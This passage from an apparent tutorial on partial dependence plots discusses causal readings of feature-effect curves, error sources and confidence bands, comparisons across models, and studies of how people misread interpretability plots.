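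The curve has this causal meaning under two conditions:

- **The feature doesn't affect any of the other features.** Otherwise, holding them fixed removes part of its effect.
- **The other features block every back-door path.** A back-door path is a route by which something else makes the feature and the outcome vary together. Usually this means that the data must include the common causes of both, as severity is here.

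Adding features doesn't always help with the second condition. Suppose a hospital admits people who are very ill or who have nobody to care for them at home. Admitted patients who have help at home will tend to be more ill than those who don't, even if help and illness are unrelated in the population. Holding admission fixed therefore creates a misleading association. In a diagram from Zhao and Hastie, adjusting for one common cause opens a new path in this way, so the analyst must also adjust for another variable.

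An analyst generally can't tell from the data alone whether these conditions hold, and so needs to know how the features came about. The model must also closely match the true relationship, including for the altered records, where it may be extrapolating.

### Air pollution and house prices

Zhao and Hastie tried this on the Boston housing data, which researchers gathered to find out how much people would pay for clean air. They assumed that air pollution doesn't affect the other features, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that these features block all the back-door paths. They consider the first assumption reasonable but acknowledge that it rests on their judgment.

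The curves from three tree-based models suggest that house prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, then drop. In the random forest, the individual curves all drop at the same place, so the effect seems to depend little on the other features. If this is causal, cleaning the air would raise prices only in the most polluted districts.

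Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from something missing from the data. The first assumption is also doubtful, because pollution may drive richer people away, and the share of residents of low status is one of the other features. The curve would then leave out any effect of their departure on prices.

### When the feature changes other features

A feature that carries part of another feature's effect is called a mediator. Suppose a model's risk score is

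0.1 · age + 0.05 · blood pressure,

and blood pressure rises by one unit with each year of ageing. Here is the score for one person:

| | Age | Blood pressure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 130 | 11.5 |
| Age overwritten with 60 | 60 | 130 | 12.5 |
| Ten years later | 60 | 140 | 13 |

The partial dependence curve for age has a slope of 0.1, but a year of ageing raises the score by 0.15. The curve shows only the direct effect of age, while the total effect also includes the effect through blood pressure. The direct effect is still useful for predicting the score when blood pressure is held fixed. If a drug kept the person's blood pressure at 130, the score after ten years would be 12.5.

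The M-plot, which averages predictions for people of each age, would have a slope of 0.15 if average blood pressure rose by one unit per year of age in the data. If ageing itself caused that rise, ageing by a year would raise the score by 0.15. But if older patients had higher blood pressure only because their generation grew up eating more salt, it would raise the score by only 0.1. The data, the predictions and the M-plot are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know why age and blood pressure are related to tell which one applies.

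Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. In the Boston data, house prices tend to rise with distance from the city's employment centres. But in the random forest's individual curves, predicted prices fall as distance increases, with most of the drop close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people will pay more to live near the centre, all else being equal, but that central districts have disadvantages, such as more crime, that lower prices overall.

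The asthma pattern may correctly reflect asthma's total effect on survival under the admission policy of the time. Asthma led to intensive care, which improved survival, and none of the model's features recorded that care. The effect would no longer apply if a hospital used the model to change the policy.

### What could a causal effect of age mean?

Nobody can set a person's age the way doctors can lower blood pressure. We could define the effect of age as the effect of growing older, including everything that changes along the way. Comparing people of different ages might seem enough to measure this, because nothing else in a medical record causes a person's age.

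Zhao and Hastie make a similar argument about a car's country of origin, which comes before its weight and engine size. They take the raw difference in fuel economy between American, European and Japanese cars as the total effect of origin. Japanese cars use the least fuel, but the American cars in the data have engines more than twice as large on average. With engine size and the other features held fixed, the random forest's predictions differ only slightly by origin.

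The argument is weaker for people. The 80-year-olds in a dataset were born earlier than the 50-year-olds and are the survivors of their generation. Following the same people over time would avoid comparing generations, but medicine may change as they age.

The age curve in the pneumonia model shows only what age adds to the prediction once the model has accounted for heart failure, kidney tests and the number of other diseases. People often develop such conditions as they age, so the total effect of ageing from 50 to 86 is probably larger than the curve's rise.

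A researcher might instead be interested in something that happens at a certain age but, unlike age, can be changed, such as retirement or a change in treatment. If the jump in risk at 67 comes from a change in health insurance, then different insurance rules could remove it. But Caruana and colleagues warn that such details could also come from overfitting, interactions or correlations with other variables, including unmeasured ones. If researchers suspected that doctors' decisions caused the jump, they could test this by showing doctors case descriptions that differ only in the patient's age.

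### Causal dependence plots

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, propose a curve that lets the other features respond. The analyst first supplies a causal model of the features, for example

blood pressure = 80 + age + personal deviation.

The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Work out each person's deviation from their own record. A 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 140 has a deviation of +10.
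2. Enter a new age and calculate the blood pressure that this person would then have. At 60, it would be 150.
3. Run the predictive model on the altered record. In the example, the score rises from 12 to 13.5.
4. Repeat this for every person and every age on the grid, and average the predictions at each age.

The result is a total dependence plot, which here has a slope of 0.15. If the analyst instead resets blood pressure to its recorded value before running the model, the slope is 0.1, and the plot is identical to the partial dependence plot. Loftus and colleagues prove that these two plots match in general. A partial dependence plot therefore always shows a direct causal effect on the model's output, but not necessarily on the real outcome.

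They illustrate the difference with simulated data on parents' income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salaries S:

F = 2P³ + noise, and S = F − P² + noise.

Raising P from 0 to 1.5 lowers S by 2.25 if funding stays fixed, but raises it by 4.5 if funding responds. The partial dependence curve for a random forest trained on these data rose slightly, although the true direct effect is negative. The curve described the forest correctly but would have misled anyone who used it to learn about salaries.

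The two kinds of plot also differed on real data about proteins in human cells. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein from the levels of others. As a protein called PKA increased, the prediction fell overall in the partial dependence, ALE and SHAP plots but rose in the total dependence plot.

The total dependence plot relies on an accurate causal model. The analyst has to specify which features the chosen feature affects, directly or indirectly, and by how much, but doesn't need to know what causes the outcome, because the plot describes predictions. In a simulation where one feature caused two others, Loftus and colleagues deliberately reversed one of the arrows in the causal model, and the plots were misleading even though the predictive model was good.

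When the causal model is uncertain, they suggest drawing the curve under several plausible ones. They did this for a model that classifies breast tumours. An algorithm for finding causal structure couldn't determine whether cell size affects cell shape or the reverse, and the total dependence plot for cell shape changed noticeably depending on which direction they assumed.

### Repeated admissions for heart failure

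A causal explanation is easy to add after seeing a curve. In *Interpretable prediction of 3-year all-cause mortality in patients with chronic heart failure*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest on data from 626 patients at a hospital in Kunming, China, 294 of whom had died. In the partial dependence plot, predicted survival falls as hospital admissions increase to four, then improves with further admissions. Xu and colleagues suggest that patients with more admissions may comply better with treatment, and that timely admission gives them effective care.

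They report no measure of compliance. Elsewhere they write that more admissions indicate severe heart failure and a worse prognosis. This fits their raw data, in which patients who died had a median of four admissions and survivors had three. They also write that their SHAP plot confirms that more admissions are beneficial, but they describe patients with few admissions as mostly having positive SHAP values, which in this plot mean better predicted survival.

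The selection of patients could also explain the improvement. Xu and colleagues started with 1,222 patients but kept only those who had died or had more than three years of follow-up. Patients who return to hospital often may be easier to follow. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with few admissions die, and so do 40 of 100 with many. If the researchers follow half of the survivors with few admissions and 90 percent of those with many, they keep 30 and 54 survivors. The recorded death rates are then 57 and 43 percent, even though admissions make no difference to the risk of death.

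Patients also had to live long enough to be admitted a fifth time, which could explain the improvement if the count included admissions during the follow-up period. Or the improvement could be noise, since at most a quarter of the patients had more than four admissions.

To support their explanation, Xu and colleagues would need to count admissions up to a fixed date and then find out what happened to every patient. They would also need to measure compliance, for example from pharmacy records. They would then have to show that patients with more admissions complied more, and that compliance predicted survival among equally ill patients. If compliance explains the improvement, adding it to the model should make the rise in the curve shrink or disappear.

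Even then, it would matter whether compliance or admission had helped. Careful patients might both take their medicine and go to hospital promptly, in which case admitting other patients more often would not help them. A trial that randomly assigned some patients to get help with taking their medicine would test the effect of compliance. Testing the effect of timely admission would require a separate trial, in which the hospital randomly chose which borderline cases to admit.

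## How reliable is an estimated curve, and do people read it correctly?

Xu and colleagues computed their heart failure curve from one forest trained on 626 patients. A forest trained on 626 other patients would have been different, and its curve might have shown a larger improvement after four admissions, or none.

How much this matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst who wants to describe how a given model behaves only needs enough reference data to average over. If the aim is to learn about heart failure, the analyst uses the model's curve to estimate a true curve, which is the partial dependence curve of a perfect model that always returns the real average outcome for patients with given features.

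### Four sources of error

In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues divide the error of an estimated curve into four parts:

- Model bias is the error that remains on average over many training samples. A straight-line model of a curved relationship has this error however much data it gets.
- Model variance is the variation between curves when the same method trains on different samples.
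- Estimation bias can arise when the analyst averages over the same cases that trained the model.
- Estimation variance comes from averaging over a limited number of cases.

At each value of the feature, the average squared error is

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

Averaging makes the curve steadier than the predictions behind it. Predictions that are too high for some cases can offset predictions that are too low for others, and the curve's model variance is never larger than the average variance of the individual predictions.

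The last part has a simple formula:

estimation variance at x = variance of the individual curves' heights at x / number of cases.

In the invented smoking model, half of the population smokes. The individual curves have heights of 6 and 10 at age 70, so their variance is 4. With 100 cases, the estimation variance is 4/100 = 0.04, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.2 percentage points.

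In the additive version, smoking adds 3 points at every age, so the individual curves for smokers and non-smokers are always 3 points apart. With 100 cases, this gives a standard error of 0.15 points, which is the same at every age. If the sample happens to contain 55 smokers instead of 50, the whole curve is 0.15 points too high, and centring it removes the error. Heiß and colleagues show that the estimation variance of a centred curve is always zero if the feature has no interactions in the model. A single case would then be enough to draw the curve's shape. Centring helps less in the original smoking model, because risk rises by 8 points between 50 and 70 for smokers and by 4 for non-smokers, so the proportion of smokers in the sample also affects the shape.

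ALE curves, which add up average changes in prediction over small intervals, also have no estimation variance when the model has no interactions. When it does, they need more data than partial dependence curves. If an analyst divides 1,250 cases into 100 intervals, each average uses only 12 or 13 cases, while every point on a partial dependence curve uses all 1,250. ALE can also be biased because the intervals have some width or because some are empty.

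### Training data or held-out data?

Modellers normally measure a model's accuracy on held-out cases, which it didn't see in training. Some also draw their partial dependence curves from held-out cases, because the model may have overfitted the training data. Others use the training data because there is more of it. In theory, using held-out data rules out estimation bias in the curve.

Heiß and colleagues tested both choices on simulated data from three formulas. One was x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁·x₂, where the two features have a correlation of 0.9. Another was the formula with a sine and a parabola that Greenwell and colleagues had used to test their importance score, and the third came from the physics of interfering waves. Each dataset had 1,250 or 10,000 cases and included two irrelevant features. The researchers fitted boosted trees and additive models with pair terms, each in a well-tuned version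 and a deliberately overfitted one, and drew the curves in three ways:

1. Train on all the cases and average over the same cases.
2. Train on 80 percent of the cases and average over the other 20 percent.
3. Use cross-validation: split the cases into five parts, train five models that each leave out a different part, draw each model's curve from the part it left out, and average the five curves.

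They repeated every combination 30 times with new data. The table shows how much the curves for x₁ varied between repetitions, for boosted trees trained on 1,250 cases from the sine formula.

| Variance of the curve for x₁ | Training data | Held-out 20% | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, well-tuned | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Partial dependence, overfitted | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
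| ALE, well-tuned | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| ALE, overfitted | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |

The true curve rises by about 7 at most. A variance of 0.022 corresponds to a typical error of 0.15, which would hardly change how the curve looks, but a variance of 4.66 corresponds to an error of more than 2. Held-out data gave the least stable curves in every row because there were only 250 held-out cases, which for ALE leaves two or three per interval.

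Estimating partial dependence from training data caused negligible bias, even in overfitted models. For accumulated local effects (ALE) with 1,250 cases, bias was often smaller with training data than with held-out data.

The researchers also measured the averaging error alone, by drawing curves directly from the true formulas with 10 to a million cases. The squared error of the partial dependence curve was roughly inversely proportional to the number of cases for a feature with interactions, and negligible at every sample size for a feature without them. For the feature without interactions, the error of the ALE curve was substantial until there were about as many cases as intervals, and then dropped sharply.

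They therefore advise drawing curves from the training data, or using cross-validation if the model may be overfitted. Permutation importance, by contrast, can be misleading on training data because it depends on the model's errors. A drawback of cross-validation for anyone auditing a particular model is that it produces the average curve of five other models.

None of the three options corrects model bias, which was the largest problem in the formula with correlated features. The true partial dependence curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope 1. With 1,250 cases and held-out data, well-tuned boosted trees had a mean squared error of 0.30, 0.29 of it from bias. Increasing the sample to 10,000 cases only reduced the error to 0.18. The additive model with pair terms had an error of 0.009 with the smaller sample, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of reference data.

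ALE did much better with the same boosted trees. Its error against the true ALE curve was 0.047 with 1,250 cases and 0.005 with 10,000. Partial dependence probably did worse because it relies on the trees' predictions for combinations of x₁ and x₂ that rarely occur. ALE's need for more data is therefore a poor reason to avoid it when features are strongly correlated.

These simulations used at most seven features and two types of model. An earlier comparison, *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), found some bias in the partial dependence curves of every algorithm it tested, even with uncorrelated features. The bias was worse for complicated relationships and for small samples with a yes-or-no outcome, as in many medical datasets. The curves were also worse for features with lower true importance.

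### Confidence bands

A confidence band around a curve shows how far chance could have moved it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) uses a random forest trained on 100 cases to show why a band is needed. The outcome depends on nine features but not on the tenth, so the tenth feature's true curve is flat. If the forest's curve for that feature has slopes and bumps, a reader who sees only the curve can't tell that they are noise.

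The easiest band to compute uses one fitted model. At each point, the analyst divides the variance of the individual curves by the number of cases, takes the square root and multiplies by about 2. This band covers only estimation variance. For the well-tuned trees in the table, estimation variance made up only about 4 percent of the total variance when the analyst used the training data, so a one-model band would have been about a fifth as wide as it should be. With a million reference cases, the band would have almost no width, even if the model had been trained on 50 patients.

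Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, propose refitting the model instead:

1. Draw a random 63 percent of the cases and train the model on them.
2. Compute the curve from the remaining 37 percent.
3. Do this 15 times and average the curves.
4. At each value of the feature, calculate the variance of the 15 heights and multiply it by 1/15 + 37/63.
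5. Take the square root and multiply by 2.14 to get the half-width of a 95 percent band.

Without the term 37/63, step 4 would be the usual formula for the variance of an average, which assumes that the 15 samples are independent. These training sets share most of their cases, so their curves resemble one another more than curves from new patients would. The extra term corrects for this overlap and makes the band about three times as wide. If the 15 heights at age 60 have a standard deviation of 1 point, the band is ±0.55 points without the correction and ±1.73 with it.

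Molnar and colleagues tested the bands in simulations with 100 or 1,000 cases, using linear models, single decision trees and random forests. A 95 percent band should contain its target 95 percent of the time. Uncorrected bands contained it 33 to 59 percent of the time, and corrected ones 80 to 98 percent. With more refits, the bands kept getting narrower although the data contained no more information, so they missed the target more often. The researchers recommend about 15 refits.

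The target in this test was the average curve the method would produce over many training samples, not the true curve. A corrected band therefore doesn't account for model bias. If every refitted model makes the same mistake, the band can be narrow and in the wrong place. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) applies the same refitting approach to partial dependence, permutation importance and SHAP.

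Some models, including linear regression, provide their own uncertainty estimates, which can also be used to draw a band from a single fit. These bands include model variance but not estimation variance. In another simulation, they contained the target only 34 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 95 to 97 percent for bands made by refitting the model. Coverage was lowest for the linear model, at about 35 percent. But a linear model without interactions has parallel individual curves, so the error its band left out was a vertical shift that centring would have removed.

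Molnar and colleagues also studied age in a heart disease dataset of 918 patients, using M-plots from random forests. This is apparently the dataset in which Nahar and colleagues took a bump in the age curve as a sign of interactions. The plot from a single forest has a bump at around age 50. In the plot averaged over 15 forests, the bump is smoother and the band is wider, so the bump is at least partly due to chance in how the single forest was fitted. Both plots show a strong rise at around 55.

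### When few patients are over 75

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 400 are in their sixties and 20 are over 75. In both groups, 20 percent die. A simple model uses only age and predicts each age group's death rate.

If the hospital drew new patients from the same population, the death rate among 400 patients would typically change by 2 percentage points, and the rate among 20 patients by 9. The right-hand end of the age curve is therefore more than four times as uncertain as the middle. But the model uses only age, so all the individual curves are identical and a band computed from this one model has no width at any age. With more features, the band would have some width, but having few older patients would not widen it, because partial dependence averages over all 1,000 patients at every age. The analyst can see the uncertainty above 75 only by refitting the model.

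*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) gives a real example of such widening. It plots students' expected mathematics grade against their Portuguese grade, and the estimate could be far from the true value for Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17. Most of the uncertainty comes from the model rather than the averaging.

Even a band made by refitting the model can understate the uncertainty where there are no data. If no patient is over 90, a forest's curve stays flat beyond that age. Every refitted forest's curve does the same, so the band may not widen even though nobody knows the risk at 100.

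Showing the number of patients is a simple way to warn readers where the curve is based on few of them. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends a bar chart of the number of cases directly below the curve, with the same horizontal axis. In the invented hospital, a reader would see at once that only 20 patients were over 75. Friedman's decile marks would show only that the last 100 patients were somewhere to the right of the last mark.

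### Different models of the same data

Refitting keeps the type of model the same, so it can't show how much the curve depends on the type. Parr and Wilson (2020), in *Partial Dependence through Stratification*, trained a random forest, boosted trees, a linear regression and a neural network on the rents of 10,000 New York apartments. They describe the four partial dependence curves for the number of bathrooms as starkly different. The curves from the two tree-based models rise in steps, while those from the linear regression and the neural network are straight lines. Parr and Wilson think the steps are more accurate here because apartments have whole or half bathrooms, but they say even experts can mistake an artifact of the model for a pattern in the data.

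Comparing the accuracy of two models often isn't enough to tell which one's curve to believe. On the heart disease data, Molnar and colleagues measured a Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome) of 0.125 for the random forest and 0.130 for logistic regression. The forest's age curve can have a bump, which a single coefficient in a logistic regression can't produce. But the forest's small advantage could come from any of the other features, so it is very weak evidence for a bump in age.

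The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally good models for the same data. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can have different curves, and considers how to choose the model that best suits a particular user. That may make the model easier to use, but a user's preference isn't evidence that a curve is right. An analyst who wants to learn about the data could instead plot the curves of several accurate models together and rely only on the patterns that appear in all of them.

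Parr and Wilson propose avoiding the model. They use a decision tree to group apartments that are similar in everything except the number of bathrooms. Within each group, they measure how the actual rent changes with each additional bathroom, then average these changes over the groups and add them up. For the New York apartments, the resulting curve rises roughly linearly. If the groups are too large, the apartments in them also differ in other ways, and if the groups are too small, the apartments in a group may all have the same number of bathrooms. The method can't reveal interactions, and an auditor can't use it to learn about a particular model.

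*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) shows that people can also manipulate a model's partial dependence plots to hide discriminatory behaviour. A plot is therefore weak evidence on its own if it comes from someone with a stake in how the model is judged.

### Do people read the plots correctly?

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists work with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Six used an additive model and its curves, and the other five used boosted trees with SHAP plots, including dependence plots for single features. The two models were about equally accurate, and everyone received a printed tutorial.

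The researchers had planted errors in the data. For 10 percent of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This put many high earners at that age, so the predictions spiked at 38. When asked about the relationship between age and income, only 4 of the 11 data scientists identified the problem. Three of the 11 noticed that two features contained the same information about education, and one noticed that a job category appeared under several names.

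In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Across the two studies, people tended to favour deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had shown them nonsensical explanations. More experienced participants were less likely to do this. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. According to *NODE-GAM* (2021), people using the additive model answered more accurately and confidently than those using SHAP, and with less mental effort.

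Everyone in the observed group had one of the tools, so this doesn't show whether the plots were better than no tool. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a control group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*.

In an experiment with preregistered hypotheses, 119 machine-learning practitioners were randomly assigned to five groups. The control group had only the data, the model and the usual code. Two groups also had fixed plots, from an additive model or from SHAP, and two had interactive dashboards.

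People with fixed plots spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers about the data and the model were 17 percent less accurate. The dashboards took more mental effort but didn't solve the problem. Experience with machine learning didn't prevent these errors either, but people who were less confident and more sceptical tended to give more accurate answers. The researchers' explanation is that people stop looking once they find a plausible answer.

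A one-feature curve can mislead readers about what would change a single prediction. In one example, a model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger will survive the sinking of the Titanic, and the reader has to find a change that would reverse the prediction. Changing the age to 70 doesn't reverse it, because the passenger is in first class. A reader might expect it to, because the age plot shows lower survival for older passengers.

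The experiment had only about 24 people per condition. The groups with fixed plots saw feature rankings and explanations of single predictions as well as one-feature curves, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the curves.

Other studies measure how hard people find the plots, not whether they read them correctly. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), the number of kinks in an additive model's curve accounted for 86.4 percent of the variance in how demanding people found it. A smoother curve would be easier to read, but smoothing can remove real steps, such as those that treatment thresholds may cause.

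Adding information to the plot can make it harder to read. In *FINCH* (2025), people with a lot of experience in machine learning tried a tool that displays interactions and uncertainty. At least one at first mistook the curve's uncertainty for the uncertainty of the model's predictions. All of them struggled with the display of interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

Two studies from 2026 are also small. *Explaining AI Without Code* had ten novices and ten experts create and interpret a partial dependence plot, but it aimed to assess usability and satisfaction. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* tested how well 25 people could read contributions from regional curves and predict the effect of changing a feature. They first received instructions on how to choose the right curve and allow for jumps. Readers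 of a published plot seldom get such instructions.

There is little evidence about how people read these plots, and none of these studies tests the ordinary partial dependence plot on its own. Researchers could test it directly by showing one group a flat average curve and another group the same curve with the individual curves behind it, then asking both groups whether the feature affects any individual's prediction.
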